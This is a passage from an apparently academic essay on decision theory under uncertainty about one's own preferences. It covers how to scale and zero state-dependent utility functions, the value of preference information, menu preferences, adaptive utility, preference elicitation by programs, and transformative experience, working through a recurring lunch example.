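Karni and Weymark (2024) defend equal ranges in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* and are open about this kind of assumption. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another as a share of the distance between her worst and best outcomes. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the options are equally good for society. They call the use of this measure a normative judgement and accept that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

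Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, studies a version of the rule in which each person's 0 is what they have before an agreement. He describes the rule as "legislating" that everyone's 0 is morally equivalent, and likewise everyone's 1. In one argument, he assumes that giving all the gains from every agreement to one person would be equally good whoever that person was. In the lunch example, this would mean that if she were equally likely to be well or sore, ordering purely for one state would be as good as ordering purely for the other. But that is the same as assuming that her scale is 1, and the scale is what she wanted to find out.

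### When a rule conflicts with her preferences

The main objection to all these rules is that they can give the woman preferences she does not have. If soup and the bagel are the only two dishes, a narrow rule makes her indifferent between them at a 0.5 chance of soreness. It also makes the person choosing between a burger and a salad indifferent at a 0.5 chance that eating meat is wrong, even if her own judgement puts that point at 0.1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the agreement assumption allow any positive scale, so accepting them gives neither person a reason to follow the rule instead of her own judgement.

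Someone could accept this and use a rule only as a default, when no comparison is available. The woman has to order something, and without a rule her order may depend on how she happened to write down her functions. With a default, she at least makes the same choice whenever her preferences, her probabilities and the options are the same.

A critic might reply that if she has no preference about the scale, any scale will do, and that if a scale of 1,000 makes her uneasy, her unease is a preference she should use directly. Her unease can reasonably rule out extreme scales, but she may be uneasy about every scale below 0.5 or above 5 and have no view about those in between, so she would still need a way to choose among them.

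Needing a default rule doesn't give her a reason to pick any particular one. With the bagel, yoghurt and soup, the rules in the first table gave scales between 0.72 and 1.42. At a 0.3 chance of soreness, she orders the bagel under all of them, so she doesn't have to pick a rule. At 0.45 the rules lead to different orders, and she would need a reason to trust one more than another. If she can say anything about how much a painful bagel matters to her, that is likely to be a better guide than the rules.

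Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys equal ranges and other proposals for comparing moral theories. She thinks they all face objections, some significant, but together give some reason for optimism. In her own approach, a person assigns probabilities directly to how choiceworthy each option might be, rather than to moral theories, and averages the possible values, weighted by those probabilities. This avoids having to connect two separate functions, but the woman could use it only if she could already put "sore with soup" and "well with a bagel" on the same scale.

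Carr is more concerned about moral views that only rank options, without defining the distances between them. We could give such a view evenly spaced numbers and then apply a normalization rule, but we would be inventing the distances. Her example has three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. With even spacing, the drop from giving $5,000 to giving $4,999 would be as large as the drop from giving $4,999 to bombing the school.

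Carr doubts that any sensible moral view is a mere ranking, since a sensible view should at least imply that the bombing is much worse. She suggests using a set of utility functions to represent a view that contains incomplete information about distances. The less of this information the view contains, the more functions the set has to include. If a view is purely a ranking, the decision methods that still apply tend to be extremely permissive, ruling out an option only if another is at least as good on every view and better on some.

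## Learning which preferences apply and keeping options open

The woman at lunch may be able to bite on a piece of bread before she orders. She would then know whether her mouth is sore and could order the right dish. How much finding out first is worth to her depends on her scale.

Suppose soup and the bagel are the only dishes, the chance of soreness is 0.3, and her scale for being sore is 3. If she orders without finding out, she does best with soup, which has an expected utility of 0.9. If she finds out first, she has a 0.7 chance of a bagel worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of soup worth 3, which gives an expected utility of 1.6. The information is worth the difference, 0.7. With a scale of 1, she would do best with the bagel if she ordered without finding out, for an expected utility of 0.7. Finding out first would raise that expected utility to 1.0, so the information would be worth 0.3.

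Now suppose she can't test her mouth but can check for a twinge in her gums, which she feels on 80% of sore days and 40% of other days.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Order without any information | 0.7 (bagel) | 0.9 (soup) |
| Order after testing her mouth | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Order after checking for a twinge | 0.7 | 1.14 |

With a scale of 3, she orders soup if she feels a twinge and a bagel if she doesn't, so checking is worth 0.24. With a scale of 1, she orders the bagel either way, so checking is worth nothing.

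These values are in units of the gap between soup and a bagel on a good day. If she would pay $2 of next month's money to close that gap, testing her mouth is worth $1.40 to her at a scale of 3 and $0.60 at a scale of 1. She should pay a dollar for the test in the first case but not in the second. No scale would make the test worth more than $1.40, because above the threshold of 2.33 she would order soup without the test, so the test only saves her from eating soup on a good day.

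Houlding defines the value of information about preferences as the expected utility of the best choice after learning minus that of the best choice before. Information about preferences also affects the value of ordinary information. Suppose the two dishes arrive under identical covers and she may keep only one. With a scale of 3, a random pick has an expected utility of 0.8. Looking under the covers raises this to 0.9, and testing her mouth without looking leaves it at 0.8, but doing both raises it to 1.6. Houlding shows that becoming surer of her preferences can also make looking less useful, since she may learn that she likes both dishes equally, and then looking is worthless.

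### When learning seems to make things worse

Free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who is certain to maximize it, because she can always ignore what she learns. The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known proof of this in the 1960s. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) asks whether this also holds for someone who does not know which theory of choice is correct.

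In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96. She thinks expected utility theory and a risk-averse rival are equally likely to be correct. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth ½ × 96 = 48. The rival theory squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so the gamble is worth only ¼ × 96 = 24. Rita can also ask an oracle which theory is correct, then gamble if it is expected utility theory and keep the sticker if it is the rival.

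| | Expected utility | Risk-averse value | Average | Average when each theory judges only the cases where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking the oracle is worse than gambling on both theories, because each theory is also used to evaluate what Rita would do if that theory were false. Russell's remedy, shown in the last column, is to use each theory only for the cases in which it is correct. Asking the oracle then comes out best.

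The lunch formula already works like this, since it uses the sore-mouth function only for outcomes in which her mouth is sore. Russell also proves, under some technical assumptions, that a person who always values even partial information about which theory is correct must rank options by a sum, with one utility function for each theory. This is another argument for adding conditional utility functions, without starting from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it doesn't determine how to scale the functions, because many different sums meet the condition.

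Valuing this kind of information can conflict with valuing information about ordinary facts. Russell describes a man, Rico, who can keep a sure 23 or take a gamble that pays 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble depends on two coin tosses. It pays 32 if the first lands tails. If the first lands heads, it pays 96 or 0 depending on the second. On the risk-averse theory the gamble is worth 22, so Rico should keep the 23. But once he has seen the first toss, the gamble is worth 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he should take it either way. By his present judgement, he therefore does better not to look at the first toss. The woman at lunch avoids this conflict because her preferences in each state satisfy Independence, but someone who gives any credence to a risk-averse theory may not avoid it.

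### Preferring a longer menu

Suppose the woman has to book a café today for lunch next week, when she will know how her mouth feels. One café serves only soup, another only bagels, and a third serves both. With a scale of 3, the cafés are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 1.6 to her. She prefers the third café to each of the others because she doesn't know which dish she will want. If she were certain of her future tastes, the third café would be no better than the better of the other two, because she would already know which dish she would order.

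The economist David Kreps reasoned in the opposite direction, from preferences between menus to uncertainty about tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes it no better either. Anyone who satisfies these conditions, along with completeness and transitivity, ranks menus as if by the formula

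V(x) = Σ_s max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the dishes *b* on menu *x*.

Here *s* is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the value of dish *b* to someone with that taste. The person chooses among menus as if she expected to learn her taste before picking a dish and valued each menu by adding up the value of its best dish under each taste she might have. Kreps derived a list of preference states from her choices instead of assuming one, much as Savage derived probabilities from bets.

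The list is not unique, however. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, at least two sets of tastes explain her choices:

| | Set A: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 | Set B: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
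| Soup | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Toast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 in set A, and 3, 5 and 6 in set B. Both sets therefore rank the menus in the same order, even though they contain different tastes. Each taste in set A has one favourite dish and a tie between the others, while no taste in set B has any ties.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a café offers a bagel and a coin toss between soup and toast, then adds a coin toss between soup and a bagel. With the tastes in set A, the addition is useless because some option already on the menu is always at least as good, so the menu's value stays at 5. With set B, the addition helps someone who likes soup best and toast least, and the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. Whether a customer would pay for the addition therefore shows which set is right.

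Dekel, Lipman and colleagues prove that the set of possible future preferences is essentially unique if each one satisfies the expected utility axioms. The main condition, which is mild, is that a person with a menu of lotteries does not care whether she may also pick between them at random. In a 2007 correction, they showed that two of the original representations needed stronger axioms than they had stated.

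This lets an observer discover preference states that nobody had listed. If the woman would pay to have toast on a menu that already has soup and bagels, she must think there is some chance of wanting toast most, even if she can't say what would cause it. Dekel and colleagues, who were interested in such unforeseen contingencies, leave open whether the person has the possible tastes in mind or only acts as if she did.

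They also drop Kreps's assumption that more choice is never worse. A dieter may prefer a café without cake because she expects to be tempted, and a long menu may be tiring to read. Their method can distinguish the states in which she wants flexibility from those in which she wants commitment.

Even a person who always welcomes more choice may not be maximizing expected utility. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon show that any such preference between menus also fits a person who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes and judges each menu by its worst case. So the woman's preference for the third café is evidence that she is uncertain, but it does not by itself show that she weights utilities by probabilities and adds them.

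### Using later choices to find the scale

The value of a longer menu again depends on both probability and scale. Adding a bagel to the soup-only menu is worth 0.7 to the woman, and adding soup to the bagel-only menu is worth 0.9. These are the same weights as before on her two utility functions.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add data about what people later choose. In their example, someone is unsure whether she will want salad or steak for dinner. Before dinner, we observe her preferences between menus, and at dinner, over many occasions, we observe how often she picks each dish. If the woman in the lunch example orders soup on 30% of the days when both dishes are available, her chance of soreness is 0.3. Her scales are then the weights divided by the probabilities, 0.7/0.7 = 1 and 0.9/0.3 = 3.

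The calculation assumes that she predicts her own choices correctly. Suppose she is sore on 30% of days but believes the figure is 10%. With a scale of 3, her menu preferences then have weights of 0.9 for being well and 0.3 for being sore. An observer who divides by the actual frequencies will calculate a scale of about 0.78. The observer can't detect the mistake from her choices, because the wrong scale and the true frequencies explain them perfectly. The observer has a better chance of noticing a state that she overlooks completely. If she would never pay to have toast on the menu but often orders it when it is there, she has failed to foresee the days when she is queasy. Ahn and Sarver characterize when this happens.

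Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, instead uses data in which a person's choices between menus can depend on conditions that an observer also sees. He finds a representation in which her beliefs are unique. To see how such conditions can help, suppose a dentist gives good and bad forecasts equally often. The woman thinks her chance of soreness is 0.1 after a good forecast and 0.5 after a bad one, and her scale is 3.

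| | Weight on being well | Weight on being sore |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecast | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 |
| Bad forecast | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 |

An observer who knows only these four weights, and that the forecasts are equally common, can work out the scale *k*. Dividing the sore-mouth weights by *k* turns each row into probabilities, and the two rows must have the same total. So 0.45 + 0.15/*k* = 0.25 + 0.75/*k*, which gives *k* = 3.

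This works because the forecast changes how likely she is to be sore without changing how much a bagel hurts if she is. If bad forecasts also came before more painful days, each row would have a different scale and the equation would give the wrong answer. If the forecasts were unrelated to whether she was sore, the two rows would be identical and every value of *k* would satisfy the equation.

### Trying things to find out what one likes

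The woman at lunch learns about her mouth whatever she orders, but a diner who has never eaten a banana has to eat one to find out whether she likes bananas. In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of such cases, which they called adaptive utility. A person starts with several utility functions that might be hers and a probability for each. She chooses the option with the highest average utility, then updates the probabilities based on what she experiences.

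Her tastes stay the same throughout, and only her beliefs about them change. By contrast, Krishna and Sadowski extend Kreps's approach to repeated decisions, such as how much to save, and allow a person's taste for consumption to vary from one period to the next.

For a single choice, adaptive utility is the same as the weighted sum, but it makes a difference when there are later choices. In an example of Houlding's, an apple is always worth 1 to a person, and a banana is worth either 0 or 2. Suppose the probability that the banana is worth 0 is 0.6, and one bite will show her which value is right. If she has only one lunch, the banana averages 0.8 and she should take the apple.

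Over two lunches, having an apple each time is worth 2. If she tries a banana first, she expects 0.8 from that lunch. At the second lunch she will have another banana if she liked the first and an apple if she didn't, which averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. The total is 2.2, so she should try the banana first. She gives up 0.2 at the first lunch and gains 0.4 at the second. Having the apple first and the banana second would be worth only 1.8, because she would have no later lunch where she could use what she learned.

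If *p* is the probability that she dislikes bananas, trying one first is worth 4 − 3*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is below 2/3. With *n* lunches, the threshold is *n*/(*n* + 1). So trying a banana is worthwhile if there are enough lunches, unless she is certain that she will dislike it.

The limit also depends on the scales. In Houlding's numbers, a liked banana is better than an apple by as much as a disliked banana is worse. If the gain were only half the loss, then with two lunches she should try a banana only if *p* is below 1/2, so at 0.6 she should stay with apples.

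Her first impression can also be wrong, since the banana may have been unripe. If it is right only 70% of the time, the second lunch averages 1.1 and the total is 1.9, so two apples, worth 2, are better. With three lunches, trying the banana first is worth about 3.04 and three apples are worth 3, so trying the banana is again slightly better.

Cyert and DeGroot also held that people should choose differently today if they expect to learn about their tastes before tomorrow, even when today's choice has no effect on what they learn. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, because a person's present beliefs already allow for everything she might learn. He is right about the fruit, where the same options return each day. But today's choice can limit tomorrow's options, as booking a café does. Suppose booking the café with both dishes lowers the woman's utility by 0.2. If she will know how her mouth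 feels by the time she orders, that café is worth 1.4 and she should book it. If she will not know, it is worth 0.7 and she should book the soup café, which is worth 0.9. Her booking does not affect what she learns about her mouth, but expecting to learn it changes which café she should book.

Another of Houlding's examples shows the value of waiting before a permanent commitment. Someone owns a machine that works half the time, and she is unsure how much this bothers her. She can replace it in the first, second or third period, for a loss of 1.5, 1 or 0.5. Each period with the old machine brings an average loss of about 0.51, so keeping it for all three would bring a loss of about 1.53, slightly more than replacing it at once. She does better than either by keeping it for one period, learning whether the breakdowns bother her more or less than she expected, and replacing it only if they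 bother her more. This plan has an expected loss of 1.42.

Working out the best plan becomes much harder as the number of periods grows, because the person has to consider everything she might learn and what she would then do. Houlding regards this as the main obstacle to using the theory in practice.

### Trial aversion

Houlding calls a reluctance to try new things trial aversion, a concept he later published with Coolen in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (2011). The definition follows the usual one for risk aversion. A person is risk-averse about money if she would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. For trial aversion, the uncertain quantity is a number θ that describes her tastes. She is trial-averse about a banana if its utility at the average value of θ is higher than its average utility over the possible values of θ.

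Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, where 1 means that she prefers apples, 2 that she likes both fruits equally, and 3 that she prefers bananas. An apple is worth 1 in every case. Houlding compares three ways in which the utility of a banana might depend on θ:

| Utility of a banana | Average | Attitude to trying it |
|---|---|---|
| ln(θ/2) + 1 | 0.90 | averse |
| θ − 1 | 1.00 | neutral |
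| e^θ − e² + 1 | 3.68 | seeking |

When θ is 2, its average, the banana is worth as much as the apple under all three formulas. But under the first formula, compared with the apple, she loses more from a banana she dislikes than she gains from one she likes, so she should choose the apple if she has only one lunch.

The comparison with risk aversion is weaker than it looks. Dollars have a meaning apart from anyone's utility, so we can ask whether a person's utility rises more slowly as she gets more of them. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are only labels for three sets of tastes. If we describe the same tastes by the logarithm of θ, the trial-averse person in the first row becomes trial-neutral, although her preferences, beliefs and choices are unchanged. Trial aversion is therefore a useful concept only when θ has a natural unit, as it does when θ is the amount of sugar at which someone enjoys her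 coffee most. Otherwise, her choice depends only on how good or bad the banana might be and how likely each case is.

Houlding suggests that trial aversion explains why people stay with familiar brands and why companies give away free samples. He also speculates that trial aversion increases with age. He cites a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by about 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which shoppers consider what they will learn from a purchase fit the data slightly better than one in which they consider only its immediate benefit. The study also found that shoppers avoided unfamiliar brands. But Erdem and Keane assumed that shoppers know what they want from a detergent and are unsure only how well each brand provides it, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people learn their own tastes.

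### Programs that ask before they choose

A program that chooses for a user is in a position like the diner's, except that it can ask questions. Around 2000, computer scientists began to treat a user's utility function as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), Chajewska and Koller estimated such a distribution from earlier users' answers.

The main data came from women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, so the decision depends on how a woman compares outcomes that combine the test, the health of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what she learns and her chances of a later pregnancy. Removing very unlikely combinations still left 66 outcomes. Interviewers could cover about ten outcomes an hour, and practitioners reported that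 inconsistent answers became much more common as people tired.

Of the 70 women in the study, 51 completed an interview about 22 of the outcomes. Chajewska and Koller assumed that the population consists of several groups, and that utilities within each group follow a bell curve around the group's average. Models with three groups fit best, though Chajewska and Koller warned that the sample was too small to reveal the true structure. A program can use such a model to estimate a new patient's unstated utilities from a few answers, and to flag answers so unusual that she may have misunderstood the question. It can also ask first about the outcomes that matter most to her decision.

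The women had compared each outcome with a gamble and rated it on a visual scale. Because these methods are known to give very different numbers, Chajewska and Koller analysed them as separate databases. Only the comparisons with gambles measure utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so a program that used the ratings to calculate expected utilities would need a further assumption about how ratings relate to choices under risk.

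Asking the single most valuable question at each step can fail. Suppose a program can book either a hotel, worth 0.6 to the user, or a trek, worth 1 if she likes both hiking and camping and 0 otherwise. The chance that she likes hiking is 0.5, and the same is true of camping, independently. The trek's expected utility is therefore 0.25, so the program would book the hotel. If it asks only about hiking, a yes raises the trek's expected utility to just 0.5, which is too low to change the booking. The same holds for camping, so each question seems worthless on its own. But asking both raises the program's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7.

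To avoid this problem, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) proposes planning whole sequences of questions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of someone who acts without seeing the true state. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step, the program either asks a question, which carries a penalty and may get a mistaken answer, or stops and makes a decision. A typical question is whether the user prefers some outcome to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

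Boutilier puts every possible utility function on a range from 0 to 1 "for convenience". In a footnote, he says that averaging over the functions makes sense only under "calibration assumptions", and suggests that readers worried about this think of the utilities as sums of money. He set out conditions for such averages the following year. In the lunch example, using the same range for both functions could change whether the program asks a question as well as what it orders. Suppose asking about the woman's mouth reduces utility by 0.5. A program that gives both functions the same range will value the answer at 0.3 and order a bagel without asking. If her scale is really 3, the answer is worth 0.7, so the program should have asked.

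Newer programs can ask questions in ordinary language and interpret free-form answers, which makes it easier to learn what someone wants in unfamiliar situations. Many of these programs also learn from large numbers of choices between pairs of options, and infer how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose. If the woman picks the bagel nine times out of ten when she is well and soup nine times out of ten when she is sore, a standard model of this kind gives her a scale of 1. That is right only if she orders with equal care in both states. If pain makes her careless, the model will underestimate how much a bagel hurts.

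## When an act changes which preferences apply

Suppose the woman can use a mouth rinse before lunch. Its foul taste lowers her utility by 0.5, where 1 is the gap between soup and a bagel on a good day. But the rinse cuts her chance of soreness from 0.3 to 0.1. She still has to order before she knows how her mouth will feel. Her scale for being sore is 3, which is enough information to choose a dish but not to decide whether to rinse.

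Zero points cancel when every option leaves the probabilities of the preference states unchanged, but the rinse changes them. Let the zero point be 0 for being well and *c* for being sore. "Sore with soup" is then worth 3 + *c*, and "sore with a bagel" is worth *c*. If she doesn't rinse, soup is the better order, with an expected utility of 0.3(3 + *c*), or 0.9 + 0.3*c*. If she rinses, the bagel is better, with an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1*c* − 0.5, or 0.4 + 0.1*c*.

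| Zero point for being sore | No rinse, then soup | Rinse, then bagel | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no rinse |
| −2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no rinse |
| −4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | rinse |
| −5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | rinse |

Her tastes in each state, her probabilities and her scale are the same in every row. Only the zero point differs, and her choice switches when it passes −2.5.

### What the zero point expresses

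Both conditional utility functions give the worse dish a 0, so the zero point *c* is the value of "sore with a bagel" compared with "well with soup". If *c* is 0, she finds these equally good. "Sore with soup" is then worth 3 and "well with a bagel" only 1, so if she could have the right lunch either way, she would give up as much as 2 units of utility to have a sore mouth. Hardly anyone feels that way about pain, so leaving *c* at 0 is not a neutral choice. If *c* is −5, even soup on a sore day is worse than either lunch on a day when she is well.

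At −2, the right lunch is equally good in both states, so she does not mind soreness in itself. She would still give up to 0.4 for the rinse, because a lower chance of soreness makes it easier to order the right dish. If she could find out how her mouth felt before ordering, the rinse would be worth nothing to her.

The zero point also depends on how we write the sore-mouth function. If we gave soup 0 and the bagel −1, a zero point of −2 would express the same judgement that −5 does now. She has to judge how good one extended outcome is compared with another in a different state. With *n* states, she needs *n* − 1 of these judgements as well as the *n* − 1 scales.

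When she compared lotteries that changed her chance of being sore, her answers put "sore with a bagel" at −4, so she should rinse. The comparison with the concert ticket is less reliable here because it treated going without lunch as equally good in both states. That assumption was harmless for choosing a dish, but here it would make the zero point −1 and count against rinsing. Similarly, rules that equalize ranges or variances set the scales but don't determine how good it is to be in each state without a further assumption, such as that the worst outcomes are equally bad.

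### What influence over the states can reveal

An observer who sees only the woman's bets on her lunches learns the products of her probabilities and scales. Drèze's idea was that if a person can change the probabilities, the observer gets a second set of products with the same scales. The products for being well and sore are 0.7 and 0.9 without the rinse, and 0.9 and 0.3 with it. If the observer can put both pairs in the same unit, solving 0.7 + 0.9/*k* = 0.9 + 0.3/*k* gives *k* = 3.

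Drèze looks for an improvement that a person values equally whichever act she chooses. Suppose an improvement to the menu adds *g* to the woman's utility when she is well and *h* when she is sore. It is worth 0.7*g* + 0.3*h* if she doesn't rinse and 0.9*g* + 0.1*h* if she does. The two values are equal only if *g* and *h* are equal. Now suppose the improvement gives her a bagel instead of soup when she is well, and a one-in-three chance of soup instead of a bagel when she is sore. If she values it equally with and without the rinse, her scale must be 3.

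A coin toss can test whether she does. In one version, she rinses and gets the improved menu if the coin lands heads, and doesn't rinse and gets the old menu if it lands tails. In the other, she rinses and gets the old menu on heads, and doesn't rinse and gets the improved menu on tails. She is indifferent between the two versions only if the improvement is worth the same to her whether or not she rinses. The test assumes that rinsing doesn't change what she likes in each state. If rinsing made bagels taste of mint, the observer would be comparing different preferences.

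Sometimes no single act can connect the utility scales for all the states. Drèze imagines a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. The sailor may cross safely, suffer minor damage in the storm or lose his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes losing the mast less likely if the storm comes, but doesn't affect whether it comes. His choices about the crew can therefore connect the scales for minor damage and a lost mast. Tomorrow's forecast will change how likely he thinks a storm is, so his plans for each possible forecast can connect those two scales to the one for a safe crossing. Drèze admits that the conditions for identifying every scale are demanding and often won't be met.

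The method is harder to apply when the observer cannot see what the person does. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, describes an Olympic archer who is indifferent among betting $100 on winning, on losing and on a coin landing heads. If the prize for losing were $100,000, he might miss on purpose. Winning might also make him rich and more willing to take risks, so both his probabilities and his utilities could vary.

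Drèze suggests a way to detect the hidden influence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the archer gets the prize for winning or for losing. If he insists on seeing the toss before the contest, he presumably plans to aim accordingly. Drèze assumes that nobody would rather see it afterwards, and shows that people then value each bet by the most favourable probabilities they can bring about. This model leaves out acts that people care about for their own sake, so it would not fit an archer who hated losing on purpose or a woman who disliked the taste of the rinse. Drèze's later account does allow visible acts to have drawbacks.

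Drèze and Rustichini claimed that influence over every state is enough to identify all the probabilities and scales. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives a counterexample with three states. At lunch, these could be a healthy mouth, sore gums and a sore tongue. The woman can influence the probability of each, but sore gums and a sore tongue are equally likely whatever she does. An observer could halve the probability of sore gums and double its scale, then raise the probability of a sore tongue by half and cut its scale to two-thirds. The probabilities would still add up to one, and her choices would be the same.

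Baccelli also objects that the method reveals what she believes will happen given each of her own acts. Someone using her opinion in another decision might need a belief that does not depend on what she does. The method fails for the many states that nobody can influence, such as the weather. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, points out that it also fails for facts already settled, such as whether she has had a gum infection since last week. His own method, betting on a related question, can still work for such facts.

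The woman already knows her probabilities, so she could use the rinse to find her zero point, *c*, instead. The most she would give up for the rinse is −0.2*c*, so if that amount is 1, her zero point is −5. As with the scale, this helps only if she knows what she would give up without calculating it first.

### Choices that change a person for good

The rinse affects one lunch, but other acts can permanently change what a person wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* led to wide discussion of such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, an experience can change someone in two ways. It can teach her what something is like when she could not have learned this otherwise, and it can change her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time often does both, and Paul's best-known example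 is having a child.

Each kind of change makes it harder to choose by expected utility. Before she has a child, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she doesn't know what utility to give it. She could list the utilities it might have and average them, as a diner does with an untried banana. Paul objects that if she bases this list on other people's reports, she leaves out her own view of her future. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

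The change in preferences would be a problem even if she could predict exactly how she would feel. If she has a child, she will judge her life by a parent's preferences, and if she doesn't, she will judge it by different ones. Her choice determines which preference state she ends up in, so the zero points matter as much as they do for the rinse.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who would prefer being single if she married, and being married if she stayed single. He argues that how she would feel about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what is prudent for her. On his view, she should compare how strongly she would favour married life if she were married with how strongly she would favour single life if she were single.

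Suppose her married self gives marriage 2 and single life 5, while her single self gives marriage 5 and single life 3. Bykvist's rule compares the 2 with the 3, so she should stay single. If we add 2 to both of her married self's numbers, they still express the same preferences, but the rule now compares 4 with 3, so she should marry. The rule avoids the circle of regret, but it needs a common zero point as well as a common scale.

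A simpler policy is to use only the preferences she has when she chooses. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests it with the case of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a theme park trip when he is ninety for an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so it would be odd for him to buy it just because he likes roller coasters now. One could argue that Erik has always valued enjoying himself and that only what he enjoys will change, but this doesn't apply to Fernando, whose aims will change. He wants to promise part of his pension to charity but expects to prefer giving it to his children when he retires, so his present and future selves disagree about the same money.

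### Counting several selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person should act on a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities, while using her present beliefs about what will happen. His main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. Although she values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, conservation suits her better because police officers have so little freedom. But people's values often adapt to their jobs, so she expects to value conformity more if she joins the police.

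| | Value of police work | Value of conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

Pettigrew leaves her past selves out of this calculation. If her present self has weight α and her later self has weight 1 − α, police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). Conservation is worth 5, since both selves in that life value it at 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. If her present self has no weight, the calculation resembles Bykvist's rule.

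Aneri's weights represent how much her future views should count, not how likely she is to hold them. She has to choose these weights even if she is certain how each job would change her. The woman at lunch, by contrast, will be either well or sore, and she weights each function partly by how likely that state is. In the summary *choosing for changing selves i*, Pettigrew compares Aneri's decision to a moral duty. She has a reason to give her future selves some weight because her choices affect them, and her past selves some weight because they may have made sacrifices that put her where she is.

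Pettigrew's example of Blandine shows why one might doubt that we can owe our past selves anything. For years she longed to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in music and wants to study particle physics. On the day a university offers her a place, friends ask her to join a band. If she gave her past self enough weight, she would choose a career she no longer wants. Pettigrew's formula permits that much weight, but it also permits very little.

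The formula also requires Aneri's present and later utilities to share a scale and a zero point. Suppose we subtract 4 from both utilities she would have as a police officer, so that police work gets 6 and conservation gets −3. Her later preferences stay the same, but with equal weights, the value of joining the police falls from 6.5 to 4.5, and she should choose conservation. Pettigrew says that police work would suit her new values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, so its later utility seems closer to 6 than to 10. If it is 6, she should join the police only if her present self has less than a third of the weight.

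The police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so lowering the officer's numbers affects only that option, and the 4 does not cancel. Pettigrew notes that the same problem arises between people when a policy affects who will exist or what they will value.

### Comparing one self with another

In *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2015), R. A. Briggs argues that it is hard to use preferences to compare how well off two people are, and that the same difficulty arises within a single life when an experience replaces one set of preferences with another. Even if we knew all of a woman's preferences with and without a child, we could not tell from them in which life she would be better off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* likens choosing for future selves to dividing resources between people, since neither mind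 has access to the other.

Someone could avoid Briggs's conclusion by denying that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. If well-being is pleasure, for example, we can ask which life contains more of it, though pleasure is hard to measure. Another reply is that a person has more insight into her other selves than into strangers. Pettigrew thinks this may be true on average, but not in the cases that trouble people most. A childless woman may find it easier to imagine being a childless friend than being herself as a parent. He rejects extended preferences for the same reason, since they would require her to compare being herself now with being her future self.

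He considers several other ways to align the two functions. He rejects the equal-range rule because it would raise a man's utility for a lemon ice cream whenever he imagined a torture worse than any he had imagined before.

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested aligning moral theories at outcomes on which they agree. Aneri might likewise use ice cream to align her utility functions from before and after joining the police. The difference in utility between chocolate and vanilla may stay the same, which would fix her scale but not her zero point. But she can't assume that either flavor keeps the same utility, because a full description of the outcome includes her job, which she will value differently. Even "eating chocolate ice cream", with no job mentioned, would have a higher utility for her later self, who would be certain that she was a police officer and glad of it.

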